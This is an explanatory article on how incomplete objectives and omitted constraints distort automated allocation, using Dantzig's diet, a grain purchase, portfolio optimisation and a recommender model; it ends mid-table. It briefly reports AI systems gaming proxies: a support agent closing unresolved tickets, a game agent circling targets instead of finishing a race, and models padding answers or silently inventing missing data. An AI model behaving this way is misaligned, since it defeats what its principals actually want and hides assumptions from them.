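# Incomplete objectives and missing constraints in automated resource allocation

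## The parts of an allocation problem and how one goes missing

Automated resource allocation uses a computer program to decide how to divide something limited, such as nurses among wards, grants among applicants or orders among suppliers. People usually write down a quantity to maximise or minimise and the conditions that any acceptable answer must meet. A program called an optimiser, or solver, then searches for the allocation with the best score. Some organisations now give such jobs to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that take instructions in ordinary prose. An optimiser doesn't account for wishes that nobody wrote down, and an agent may or may not guess them, so an allocation can score very well and still be one that nobody would accept.

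### Dantzig's diet

George Dantzig proposed the simplex method in 1947. It became a standard way of solving linear programs, problems in which the score and the conditions are all weighted sums. Its first large test was George Stigler's problem of finding the cheapest adequate diet from 77 foods. A few years later, Dantzig used the method to plan his own diet. In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) recalled that his doctor advised him to lose weight when he was working for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He resolved to eat whatever menu RAND's IBM 701 computer produced.

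The new model covered more than 500 foods, and daily calories had to stay under 1,500. Saving money no longer interested him. He wanted not to be hungry, and after some thought he chose to maximise the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it. In symbols the problem looks roughly like this:

maximise Σ (wᵢ − hᵢ) xᵢ

subject to Σ cᵢ xᵢ ≤ 1,500; Σ nₖᵢ xᵢ ≥ rₖ for each nutrient k; xᵢ ≥ 0 for each food i

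Here xᵢ is the amount of food i on the day's menu, wᵢ its weight per unit, hᵢ the weight of its water, cᵢ its calories and nₖᵢ its content of nutrient k. The body needs at least rₖ of nutrient k.

The amounts xᵢ are the decision variables, the quantities the program sets. The sum on the top line is the objective. Each condition below it is a hard constraint, which no menu may break; an allocation may break a soft constraint, but with a stated penalty. The menus that satisfy every written constraint make up the feasible set, and the solver returns the one with the highest score, so nothing outside the objective and the written constraints affects the choice.

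The principal is the person or body on whose behalf the program allocates. The word comes from economics. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that Jensen and Meckling used it in 1976 for someone who engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decisions to them. Dantzig was principal, modeller and test subject at once. In a larger organisation, a stakeholder describes the task, specialists interpret it, mathematicians formulate it and programmers write the code, and a requirement can be lost at any of those steps.

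Dry weight was a proxy objective. Dantzig used it because he could not look up fullness in a table, but it captured only part of what makes food filling. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a modern example, in which a support agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" closes them without resolving them.

Dantzig's wife Anne found the first menu a bit weird but conceivable, except for the 500 gallons of vinegar. The data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with a water content of zero, so every ounce counted as filling. The amount may be exaggerated, since Dantzig wrote the story down almost forty years later, and 500 gallons would fit under a 1,500-calorie limit only if vinegar had at most three calories a gallon. But the cause was clearly a data error, and with the correct water content vinegar would have scored close to zero. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food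 and took it off the list instead of correcting the figure.

The next day's menu included 200 bouillon cubes. Dantzig stirred four into a cup of hot water, found it was brine and spat it out. He telephoned his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. The doctor replied that they did not need one, because "most people had enough sense not to consume too much". The fault this time was a missing constraint, which everybody involved would have endorsed, rather than a wrong figure. Dantzig added a limit of three cubes a day. By his account, that is how upper bounds on variables entered linear programming.

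The next menu included two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted that he would make it to the hospital if he ate that much and would allow a couple of cupfuls at most, so Dantzig capped bran. The following menu was almost the same, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran, apparently because the two foods had similar nutritional contents. A cap on one item removes some menus from the feasible set, and the solver returns the best one left. If another food has nearly the same coefficients, the new menu will be close to the old one. The Dantzigs presumably wanted a more general constraint, such as a limit on how much of any single food a person should eat in a day, but they had written down only one instance of it. The salt repair had the same weakness, since it limited cubes but not salt from other foods.

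Anne ended the experiment. She took some good ideas from the printed menus and put her husband on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.

### Omission, wrong number, broken rule

An omitted requirement is something that the people responsible for an allocation want from it but that appears in neither the objective nor the constraints, such as the salt limit. The vinegar entry was a wrong number, which someone can find by checking the data against the real world, but finding an omission requires knowing what people want.

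A violated constraint, unlike a missing one, is in the model but not met by the solution. A menu of 1,800 calories would have broken a rule in Dantzig's model, and anyone could have caught the error by checking the menu against the list of constraints. The menu with 200 bouillon cubes would have passed that check. A sound solver does not return solutions that violate the constraints it is given, but a constraint can still be left out when the model is turned into a program. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies the errors that language models make when they turn a verbal problem into formulas and code, including constraints that appear in the formulas but not in the code.

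The distinction between a wrong number and a missing requirement is not always sharp. In one example from Li and colleagues, a staff schedule should limit weekly hours to between 0 and 40. If a modeller writes 8 as the upper limit, turning a weekly cap into a daily one, the number is clearly wrong. Leaving out the upper limit omits a requirement, but one could equally say that the limit has been set to infinity. *OptArgus* puts both mistakes in the same category.

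An allocation problem can also be missing numbers. *OptiMind* (2025), which cleaned up collections of test problems, found some with missing data. One airline problem gave the cost of assigning an aircraft to two routes and then ended the list with "and so on". OpenAI's o-series models made up reasonable values and carried on. A modeller or an AI agent that fills in a missing fact without asking or saying so is making a silent assumption. The value may be a good guess, but the person approving the result does not know to check it.

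Working systems show the same mixture of faults. *Online Rack Placement in Large-Scale Data Centers* (Baxi, Cummings and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that recommends where to put new server racks in Microsoft's data centres. In a pilot at 13 centres, some bad recommendations arose because the records did not show that certain rooms were unavailable and certain rows already reserved. Others arose because the model lacked some of the engineering groups' requirements, which better records would not have fixed. After the team added these requirements, rejections for that reason fell from over 40% to under 20%, and most of those that remained concerned one type of rack outside the model's scope.

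An omission can also go unnoticed until prices or supplies change, because the model still gives the right answer if the best allocation happens to satisfy the missing condition. For this reason, Li and colleagues do not treat a matching objective value as proof that a model is correct.

### Four kinds of omission

Requirements go missing for different reasons, and a method that finds one sort may be useless against another.

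Some constraints are left out because they seem too obvious to state. The nutritional standard in Dantzig's diet problem was written for people, who would already know to limit salt. A 2025 post on the blog Conversable Economist retells the story and applies the same warning to artificial intelligence. Li and colleagues describe a similar problem in airline crew scheduling, where a model covers every flight but lacks the rule that a crew's chain of duties must start and end at its home base. The resulting plan leaves people at the wrong airport, though its cost and coverage look excellent. Experts may well not mention such rules in an interview, because they do not think of them as rules, but they state them at once when they see a bad draft, as Anne did when she saw the bran in Dantzig's diet.

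Other requirements are known in practice, but nobody has put them into words. Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling*, studied the planning of log trucks in Canada, where planners routinely change the optimiser's plan by hand before using it. They follow conventions and seasonal habits, and they know which resources go together. The set of plans they would accept is therefore often much smaller than the model's feasible set. Abdellaoui and colleagues set aside revisions forced by road closures and equipment failures, which do not point to an unstated rule because they happen at random and do not recur in the same form.

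People who know a rule but haven't written it down tend to correct the model's answer rather than the model. *TACIT* (Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A manufacturer chooses a number of motors, x, and a number of machines, y, to maximise 2x + 5y, subject to 2x + 3y ≤ 10 and x + y ≤ 4. The best whole-number plan is no motors and three machines, which scores 15. But every machine needs a motor, and the model lacks that rule, so a planner changes the plan to two of each. This lowers the score to 14, so a performance report would show the correction as a loss. The planner also hasn't stated the missing rule, x ≥ y, and many other rules would explain the same change. The problem remains when a language model writes the formulas from a verbal description, because a requirement missing from the description is unlikely to appear in the formulas.

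A third sort of requirement is hard to measure. The Dantzigs all knew that a meal should be pleasant to eat, but no table listed a coefficient for it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) takes an example from the economists Holmström and Milgrom. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less of the creative problem-solving that nobody can score, and a flat salary may serve it better. Similarly, giving an optimiser one more measurable target can worsen whatever remains unmeasured. Even after finding a requirement of this sort, somebody must still choose a proxy for it or leave that part of the decision to a person.

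Finally, a requirement can be missing because nobody foresaw the need for it. OpenAI once rewarded a learning system with the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and the system scored highly by circling a group of targets without finishing the race. The designers wanted it to finish, but had not realized it could score well without doing so. Interviewing them beforehand would not have produced a rule about finishing, and past decisions do not cover situations that have never arisen. The sensible precaution is to limit the harm a bad allocation can do.

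The kinds overlap, and the same gap can be of different kinds for different people. The doctor thought the salt limit too obvious to mention, whereas Dantzig had not foreseen it because he had never thought about salt.

### Why some incompleteness is normal

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that these omissions are not all due to carelessness. They draw a comparison with contracts, which economists and lawyers have studied as a way to get one person to act for another. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts, even short ones, don't do this. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side means it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

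Contracts are left incomplete mostly for good reasons. People cannot think of every contingency. Thinking and drafting cost money, and past some point another clause costs more than it is likely to save. Some conditions are useless in a contract because no court could verify them. Sometimes the parties leave a term open on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find parallel reasons in the design of reward functions, which set the objectives of learning systems: limited foresight, the cost of engineering, goals that nobody yet knows how to implement, and planned revision. They grant that some faults come from bad drafting, but call misspecification in general "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

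Their argument implies that a person approving a system should instead ask whether a further search for requirements would have been worth the effort, and what happens when a gap shows up. It does not excuse every gap. Dantzig planned to revise his model by running it, looking at the menu and adding a bound, which was reasonable when a bad draft led only to a mouthful of brine. The same method is reckless where the first allocation takes effect before anyone has looked at it.

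Incompleteness is a worse problem for machines than for people, because human contracts also rest on unwritten terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. The robot knocks over a vase in its path because the reward function doesn't cover vases. A human mover under the same agreement would walk around the vase, because courts, employers and the mover's own conscience would all treat breaking it as wrong. Law and custom fill the gaps in human contracts, but nothing similar fills the gaps in a linear program. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to language models, whose training rewards are also incomplete. A model rewarded for helpfulness may learn to write long answers because they score well.

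However, language models learn a good deal about customary practice from their training text, and this has weakened the contrast since 2018. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, took three real contracts, hid one negotiated clause in each, and asked language models, lawyers and lay readers to choose among four accounts of what the parties had agreed. The models chose correctly 88% of the time, lawyers 59% and lay readers 55%. Six models averaged 87% on another 119 recent contracts. All six failed on the same five contracts, where the hidden clause reversed a usual market or legal default. A language model would therefore probably have supplied Dantzig's salt limit, but it is less dependable on requirements peculiar to one buyer or hospital.

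The experiment was also easier than the real task in one respect, because Arbel and Hoffman gave every reader a dispute that depended on the hidden clause, so the readers knew where the gap was. Someone building an allocation system has to notice that there is a gap. Agents that had to discover unstated requirements by exploring a simulated setting did much worse. In early 2026, the best of the 16 models tested in *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) passed 48.3% of scenarios.

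### The grain purchase

A small purchasing problem has the same parts. A buyer needs 1,000 tonnes of grain and has offers from four suppliers, any of which could fill the whole order. Each supplier fails to deliver 5% of the time, independently of the others.

| Supplier | Price per tonne | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | 5% |
| B | $205 | 5% |
| C | $210 | 5% |
| D | $230 | 5% |

The decision variables are the tonnes to order from each supplier: a, b, c and d. The buyer, who is the principal, tells the optimiser to make the bill as small as possible:

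minimise 200a + 205b + 210c + 230d

subject to a + b + c + d = 1,000; a, b, c, d ≥ 0

The feasible set contains every way of dividing 1,000 tonnes among the four suppliers. The cost ranges from $200,000, if everything comes from A, to $230,000, if everything comes from D, and an equal split costs $211,250. The bill is a proxy objective, because the buyer wants grain in the warehouse and the formula counts only the price of ordering it. The buyer has the failure rates on file, but they appear in neither the objective nor the constraints. Adding average deliveries to the model would not help much. On these figures every split has the same expected delivery, 950 tonnes, so a buyer who compares averages would see only a difference in price.

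## Why an optimiser concentrates resources unless told to spread them

Given the four prices and the total of 1,000 tonnes, a solver orders everything from A for $200,000. This is the right answer to the problem as the buyer wrote it, but it leaves a one-in-twenty chance of an empty warehouse and gives B no business even though B's price is only 2.5% higher. The concentration follows from how linear programs work, even though the model contains no preference for a single supplier. Two other effects also favour concentration. An average stays the same however widely the buyer spreads the order, and the option with the best estimate is often one that somebody has overrated.

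### Corners of the feasible set

Suppose the order is 500 tonnes from A and 500 from B. Moving one tonne from B to A keeps the total at 1,000 and saves $5. Each further tonne saves another $5, because in the model A's grain doesn't become more expensive or less useful as the order grows. The savings continue until nothing is ordered from B. The same reasoning applies to any pair of suppliers with different prices, so the optimiser places the whole order with the cheapest supplier. If A and B charged the same, every split between them would cost the same, and ordering everything from A would still be among the best answers.

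The general argument works the same way. Suppose a linear program has m equality constraints, plus the condition that no quantity is negative, and that some best allocation uses more than m items.

1. Consider changing only the items in use. Keeping the m equations true puts m conditions on more than m changes, so at least one combination of changes, not all zero, satisfies every equation.
2. Each item in use has a positive quantity. A small step along that combination is therefore feasible, and so is a small step in the opposite direction.
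3. Costs are linear, so if one step raised the cost, the opposite step would lower it. Neither can lower it, because the allocation was already the best. The cost must stay the same both ways.
4. Step in whichever direction reduces some item, and continue until the first item reaches zero. The new allocation costs the same and uses fewer items.

Repeating these steps until no such combination exists leaves a best allocation with at most m items. This allocation is a corner of the feasible set, a point that does not lie between two other feasible points. The grain purchase has one equation, so one supplier is enough. Its feasible set is a tetrahedron whose four corners are the four single-supplier orders. The simplex method moves from corner to corner, so it returns a concentrated allocation even when a spread one would be equally good.

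Many real constraints are minimums rather than equations, such as "at least 70 grams of protein". A modeller can turn a minimum into an equation by introducing a slack variable, the amount by which the diet exceeds the minimum. A positive slack counts as an item in use, so every minimum that the diet exceeds takes up one of the m places. A corner solution therefore can't include more foods than the number of minimums it meets exactly.

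Corner solutions also respond to prices in jumps. A could raise its price to $204.99 without losing any of the order, but at $205.01 it would lose the whole order to B. *Least-cost diets to teach optimization and consumer behavior* (Wallingford and Masters, 2025) reports similar behaviour in diets. The same constraints often stay binding as prices change, and most substitution is between foods with very similar nutrient densities, much as molasses replaced bran on Dantzig's menu.

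### Stigler's diet

George Stigler's diet problem of 1945 shows the rule at a larger scale. A diet chosen from 77 foods had to meet nine constraints, the daily minimums for calories and eight nutrients. Stigler knew of no method for solving such a problem. *The Diet Problem Revisited* (Bassi, 1976) recounts that he discarded any food that provided less of every nutrient per dollar than some other food, then experimented with the rest. He arrived at a diet of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans, costing $39.93 a year at 1939 prices.

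In 1947 Jack Laderman of the US National Bureau of Standards put the problem to the new simplex method. Nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 man-days on it and found a diet costing $39.69, so Dantzig noted that Stigler's guess had been only 24 cents too high. A modern solver needs about a millisecond. The output in Google's *The Stigler Diet Problem* comes to $39.66 a year:

| Food | Spending per year | Share of spending |
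|---|---|---|
| Dried navy beans | $22.28 | 56.2% |
| Wheat flour | $10.77 | 27.2% |
| Cabbage | $4.09 | 10.3% |
| Spinach | $1.83 | 4.6% |
| Beef liver | $0.69 | 1.7% |

Nine constraints allow at most nine foods. This diet exceeds the minimums for protein, iron, thiamine and niacin and meets the other five exactly, so five foods are enough. It includes none of the other 72. Bassi repeated the exercise with 117 foods and 16 nutritional requirements at 1975 prices. The cheapest diet contained seven foods and met exactly seven of the requirements with no excess.

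The rule gives only an upper limit, so the answer can be more concentrated. Dominguez Velad's *Diet and Other Input Models* works through a textbook case with eight kinds of precooked dinner and a week's requirement of four vitamins. The cheapest plan, at $88.20, is 46⅔ packages of macaroni and cheese and nothing else. Those packages happen to supply exactly the required amount of three vitamins and more than enough of the fourth. Requiring exactly the specified amount of each vitamin, rather than at least that amount, adds chicken and meat loaf to the plan and raises the cost by only $1.79.

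More constraints tend to produce more varied answers, even when none of them concerns variety. Wallingford and Masters point out that early diet models often had only a few lower bounds and therefore produced diets with extreme quantities of a few foods. Their own classroom model has 21 lower and 16 upper bounds on nutrients, plus an energy balance, and it returns familiar foods that students can imagine eating. A very concentrated answer can thus be a sign that the modeller has included too few requirements, although it does not show which ones are missing.

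### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here sᵢ is the fraction that goes to recipient or source i. The index equals 1 when one recipient gets everything and 1/n when n recipients get equal amounts. Competition authorities usually square percentages instead of fractions, which multiplies the result by 10,000. The all-A grain order scores 1. Ordering half from A and half from B gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and splitting the order equally among all four suppliers gives 0.25.

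For Stigler's diet, the sum of the squared spending shares is 0.562² + 0.272² + 0.103² + 0.046² + 0.017², or about 0.40. Dividing 1 by this index gives the number of equal shares that would be just as concentrated, which is about 2.5 for this diet of five foods.

Counting the items can be even more misleading than this. The textbook section *Optimized Diet* describes a restaurant that must add vitamins and fibre to its dishes, using carrots, white cabbage and a cellar full of probably unsaleable pickled cucumbers. The problem has three nutritional minimums, and the cheapest side dish uses all three vegetables, but it consists of 290 grams of cucumber, 38 of cabbage and 9.5 of carrot, so the index by weight is about 0.75. The corner argument limits how many items appear in the solution, but not how unevenly resources are divided among them.

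The index also depends on what the analyst measures, since shares of weight, money and calories can differ. It counts every source as separate, even those that would fail together.

### Averages do not register spread

Expected deliveries can't distinguish one grain order from another, because the split drops out of the formula:

0.95a + 0.95b + 0.95c + 0.95d = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 tonnes

Adding a bonus to the objective for each expected tonne would therefore raise every allocation's score by the same amount, and the solver would still choose A alone.

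The possible outcomes behind that average are very different, even with supplier failures as the only risk:

| Order | Index | Cost | Chance of nothing | Chance of at least 500 tonnes | Chance of all 1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from A | 1.00 | $200,000 | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Half each from A and B | 0.50 | $202,500 | 0.25% | 99.75% | 90.25% |
| A quarter from each supplier | 0.25 | $211,250 | 0.0006% | 99.95% | 81.45% |

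A second supplier makes a total failure twenty times less likely and adds $2,500 to the bill. The index H is closely related to the risk in this example because the variance of the delivery is 0.05 × 0.95 × (a² + b² + c² + d²), and the sum in brackets is 1,000² × H. The standard deviation, which measures how far deliveries typically differ from the average, is therefore about 218√H tonnes: 218 with one supplier, 154 with two equal ones and 109 with four. This formula holds only if the suppliers are equally reliable and fail independently. An objective built only from expected tonnes contains no squared quantities, so changes in H do not affect it.

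The last column shows the opposite trend. Spreading the order makes a buyer less likely to receive nothing but more likely to receive less than the full amount, because each added supplier is another that could fail. Whether spreading is an improvement depends on how much harm a partial shortage does, which the model does not include.

### The best-looking option is often overrated

So far the numbers in the model have been correct, but in practice they are often estimates. Choosing the highest estimate introduces a bias even when each estimate is unbiased. The name for this bias, the optimiser's curse, seems to come from a 2006 article by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler.

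Suppose a funder compares several programmes that are all equally good. Each estimate equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. The funder picks the programme with the highest estimate, which probably has a large positive error. On average, the winner looks 0.56 standard deviations better than it is with two programmes, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten.

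The bias does not depend on the programmes being equal. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (2019) contains a short proof. Write V for an estimate and v for a true value, let p be the option picked and let t be the one that is truly best. Then

Vₚ − vₚ ≥ Vₚ − vₜ ≥ Vₜ − vₜ

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than t, and the second holds because no option has a higher estimate than p. Because the estimates are unbiased, the last expression averages zero, so the average overestimate on the left is at least zero.

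The overestimate shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest, but slowly. For three options with true values one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) puts the average disappointment at 0.54 standard deviations, even though the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. The 2006 article had given 0.22 because of a simulation error. When the true values are two standard deviations apart, the disappointment falls to 0.21 and the choice is right 92% of the time. Errors that the options share do less damage, because they raise or lower all the estimates together and don't favour any one option.

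A biased estimate does not by itself make the choice a bad one. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses this in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he says the problem is that a naive forecast is too optimistic about the result. But the same bias can make concentration look more valuable than it is. If the funder divides the money equally among the ten equal programmes, the forecast for the whole portfolio is correct on average. If the funder gives all the money to the top scorer, the forecast is 1.54 standard deviations higher but the true result is the same, so the whole apparent gain from concentrating is error.

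The choice itself gets worse when some estimates are noisier than others. If nine of ten equal programmes have errors with a standard deviation of 1 and the tenth has a standard deviation of 3, the tenth ranks first about 31% of the time instead of 10%. To correct for this, Smith and Winkler combine each estimate with a prior expectation and give less weight to the noisier estimates. If the funder expects programmes to score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 in their true values, an estimate of 2 with an error standard deviation of 1 shrinks to 1.0, while an estimate of 3 with an error standard deviation of 3 shrinks to 0.3, and the ranking reverses. Ben-Haim raises the practical objection that somebody has to supply the probability distributions. If the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, the correction lowers the forecast but doesn't change the ranking, so a linear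 program would still give everything to the same programme.

The winner's curse is a version of this problem in purchasing, which a reader raised in a comment on Gelman's post. When bidders misjudge their costs, the lowest bid probably comes from one who underestimated them and is likely to lose money on the contract. A's price of $200 might be low for this reason. If so, A's chance of default could be higher than the 5% in the buyer's file.

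### Michaud's critique of portfolio optimisation

Investment portfolios are an important test, because the standard method includes a reward for spreading. Harry Markowitz's mean-variance optimisation, from 1952, chooses the share wᵢ of each asset to maximise

Σ μᵢwᵢ − (λ/2) Σ σᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ

where μᵢ is the asset's expected return, σᵢⱼ measures how far assets i and j move together, and λ is the investor's aversion to risk. The second sum is the variance of the portfolio, which usually falls when the investor diversifies.

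Many investment managers nevertheless ignored the method, and Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, found this understandable. Michaud thought the main problem was that the optimiser magnifies the effects of errors in its inputs. Without constraints, it can do worse than giving every asset the same weight. *Can Optimizers Think*, from New Frontier Advisors, the firm Michaud runs, explains that the optimiser gives too much weight to assets with high estimated returns, low estimated risk and low or negative estimated correlations, and drops other assets altogether because of estimation error. The firm sells a competing method, so it has an interest in the criticism, but a small calculation shows that the effect can be large.

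Take two assets with the same true expected return of 5%, the same volatility of 20% and a correlation of 0.95. The best split is half each. With estimated returns μ₁ and μ₂, the optimiser's holdings satisfy

(w₁ − w₂) / (w₁ + w₂) = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂) × (1 + 0.95) / (1 − 0.95)

The last factor is 39. If the analyst estimates the returns at 5.1% and 4.9%, an error of a tenth of a percentage point each, the split moves to 89% and 11%. With estimates of 5.5% and 4.5%, the optimiser puts 245% of the money into the first asset and funds this by selling short 145% of the second. If the assets were uncorrelated, the factor would be 1, and estimates of 5.1% and 4.9% would move the split only to 51% and 49%. Dividing money between two closely correlated assets reduces risk very little, so a tiny difference in estimated return outweighs the risk term that discourages concentration.

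In 2006 Mark Kritzman dismissed error maximisation as hype, using two example portfolios, and Michaud's *Comment on: Kritzman* (2019) is a reply. The two-asset example gives Kritzman's view some support. Moving from an even split to 89% and 11% raises the portfolio's volatility only from 19.7% to 19.9%, since the assets are nearly interchangeable. An error that greatly changes the allocation can therefore do little harm by the model's own measure. It could still do a lot of harm if the favoured asset failed for a reason that the correlations do not reflect, such as fraud.

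*Extreme mean-variance solutions* (2009) attributes the extreme portfolios less to estimation error than to modelling the investor's problem with only a budget constraint, which would make them a case of omitted requirements. The two explanations are compatible, because the missing constraint allows extreme positions and the estimation error determines which asset receives the most money. A ban on short selling would rule out the 245% position, but with the same wrong estimates the optimiser would then put 100% into the first asset.

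*Enhanced Portfolio Optimization*, by Pedersen, Babu and Levine, reports that mean-variance optimisation often makes large, unintuitive bets that perform poorly, and that researchers have found it hard to beat a portfolio with equal amounts in every asset. Michaud's 1989 article, however, says that optimisation combines an investor's objectives and constraints better than many ad hoc methods do. It recommends adjusting the inputs and adding constraints based on investment considerations, rather than abandoning optimisation.

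### When the best answer is already spread

Even without a diversity requirement, an optimiser spreads resources if each extra unit in the same place is worth less than the one before. Suppose a health department has 100 nurses for two clinics and assigns x to the first and y to the second. If the benefit is 10x + 9y, all the nurses go to the first clinic. If it is 10√x + 9√y, the first few nurses at each clinic do more good than the last few. The best split is then the one where an extra nurse would add the same benefit at either clinic, which gives 55 to the first and 45 to the second.

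The grain buyer may be in a similar position. The first 500 tonnes might keep a mill running while the rest only tops up its stocks. If the buyer pays only for grain that arrives, splitting the order equally between A and B adds $2,375 to the expected bill. It also lowers the chance of losing the first 500 tonnes by 4.75 percentage points and raises the chance of losing the second 500 by the same amount. The split is worthwhile if a tonne of the first half is worth over $100 more to the buyer than a tonne of the second, so it is never worthwhile when every tonne is given the same value.

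A risk term in the objective, such as a penalty on the variance of deliveries, has a similar effect. The penalty grows with the square of each supplier's order, so each extra tonne from a supplier adds more to it than the last. As the portfolio example shows, the resulting spread is reliable only if the risk estimates are accurate.

Capacity limits also force an optimiser to spread resources, but only while they bind. If A had only 600 tonnes to sell, the solver would buy the other 400 from B, at a total cost of $202,000. An example in the NEOS Guide, an introduction to optimisation problems, limits a menu to ten servings each of corn, milk and bread. The cheapest adequate menu is 10 servings of milk, 10 of bread and 1.94 of corn, at $3.15. It includes corn only because milk and bread have reached their limits. Raising those limits to 11 removes corn from the menu and cuts the cost to $2.99.

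Dominguez Velad's dinners show how little variety an optimiser adds beyond what such bounds require. The plan must include between 2 and 10 packages of each of the eight kinds of dinner and meet new limits on sodium and calories. It costs about $117.90, with three kinds at the minimum of 2 and three at the maximum of 10. Only beef and spaghetti fall in between, and the only two other binding constraints are on sodium and vitamin B2.

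### When concentration is right, or an omission harmless

Sometimes the principal should want concentration. If a buyer pays only for delivered grain and can always replace a failed delivery at $230 a tonne, ordering from A alone has an expected cost of $201,500, against $203,875 for an equal split between A and B. The fallback protects the buyer from a shortage, so a second supplier only adds expense. A single supplier is also better if a partial delivery is worthless, for example when a process needs all 1,000 tonnes or none, because the chance of a full delivery is 95% with one supplier and 81.45% with four. Fixed costs for each supplier, such as inspections and contracts, also favour using fewer suppliers, as do discounts for large orders. A high concentration index is therefore a reason to check what would happen if the main source failed, though the consequences may be acceptable.

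Omitting a constraint likewise does no harm if the optimum happens to satisfy it. Stigler's cheapest diet supplies 147 grams of protein against a minimum of 70, and 60 milligrams of iron against a minimum of 12. Stigler would have got the same answer without these two minimums and those for thiamine and niacin. Suppose removing these four minimums allowed a cheaper diet. Because the problem is linear, a small step from the original diet towards the cheaper one would save money, and it would still meet the four minimums because the original diet exceeds them. The original diet would then not have been the cheapest to begin with. This argument can fail if quantities must be whole numbers, because small steps are then impossible.

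Solvers report a shadow price for each constraint, which is the improvement in the objective from relaxing that constraint by one unit. It is zero for a constraint with room to spare. In the NEOS example, lowering the calorie minimum from 2,000 to 1,999 saves a quarter of a cent, whereas lowering the vitamin A minimum saves nothing. A solver can't report a shadow price for a constraint that nobody wrote down, so someone must think of the requirement and check the solution against it.

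Bassi's figures include both harmful and harmless omissions. By 1975 nutritionists had identified requirements missing from Stigler's list, and Bassi could include seven of them. At 1975 prices and allowances, the cheapest diet that met only the nine older requirements cost $139.14 a year. Adding the seven new ones raised this to $159.58, so the cheaper diet must have failed at least one of them. Only two of the seven, zinc and folacin, were binding in the new solution. Leaving out the other five would have made no difference, provided that zinc and folacin were in the model.

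A harmless omission can become harmful when someone fixes another part of the model. Suppose the grain buyer has a budget of $210,000 but forgot to include it in the model. The order from A costs $200,000, so nobody notices. If the buyer then asks for an equal split among the four suppliers, the order costs $211,250, which is over budget.

Forgetting a diversity requirement is more likely to cause harm than forgetting a protein minimum. Beans are cheap and high in protein, so a diet chosen for low price tends to contain enough protein anyway. In the grain purchase, minimising price means buying every tonne from A, which violates any rule that requires a second supplier.

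## When pursuing an incomplete objective does more harm than good

An incomplete objective can still lead to an improvement. A buyer who has always ordered all the grain from D saves $30,000 by moving to A, as the solver recommends, and runs no more risk than before. A buyer who has been splitting the order equally between A and B saves only $2,500 from the same move and loses the protection of a second supplier. Falling short of the best possible allocation is common and often tolerable, but it is worse if the principal would have done better not to run the optimiser at all. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives conditions under which every incomplete objective has this effect.

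### A model of omitted attributes

The model describes the state of the world by L numbers, s₁ to s_L, called attributes. Each measures something the principal values, such as money saved or the well-being of a community. The other parts are:

- a true value U(s), which rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same;
- a resource constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, so that more of anything uses up more of a limited resource;
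- a floor fᵢ for each attribute, the lowest level it can reach;
- a proxy objective P, which rises with each of the J attributes it includes and ignores the rest, where J is smaller than L.

All three functions are continuous. The optimiser starts from some feasible state and changes it gradually, passing only through feasible states, until P approaches its highest feasible value. It may take any such route, and the principal does not intervene on the way.

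If this process settles at a state s*, every omitted attribute is at its floor there (Theorem 1). To prove this by contradiction, suppose some omitted attribute k is still above its floor.

1. Lower attribute k by a small amount ε that keeps it above the floor. P does not change, because it ignores k. C falls, so some of the resource becomes free.
2. Because C is continuous, the freed resource is enough to raise some included attribute j by a small amount δ > 0.
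3. The new state, s* − εeₖ + δeⱼ, is feasible and has a higher P than s*. (Here eₖ stands for one unit of attribute k.) But P was already at its highest feasible value at s*, so the supposition was false.

The grain purchase behaves in this way if we take its two attributes to be money saved and evenness, measured as 1 minus the concentration index. A more even order costs more, so reducing evenness always saves money, and the solver reduces it to zero.

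Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that an attribute's minimum value may also be its best value, so Theorem 1 does not show that the principal ends up worse off. That depends on what the principal gets in exchange for the reduction in the attribute.

### Four attributes of a recommender

Their own example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, which the model expresses as

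s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² ≤ 100

Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. An even split gives each of the four attributes a value of 5, for a total of 20, which is the best possible. If the minimum for each attribute is zero, optimizing the proxy gives revenue and engagement about 7.07 each and the other two attributes 0, for a total of about 14.1.

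Whether 14.1 is a loss depends on the starting point. Suppose the system begins with a ranking that is strong on diversity and well-being but earns little, and shifts resources evenly towards the proxy:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting value | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
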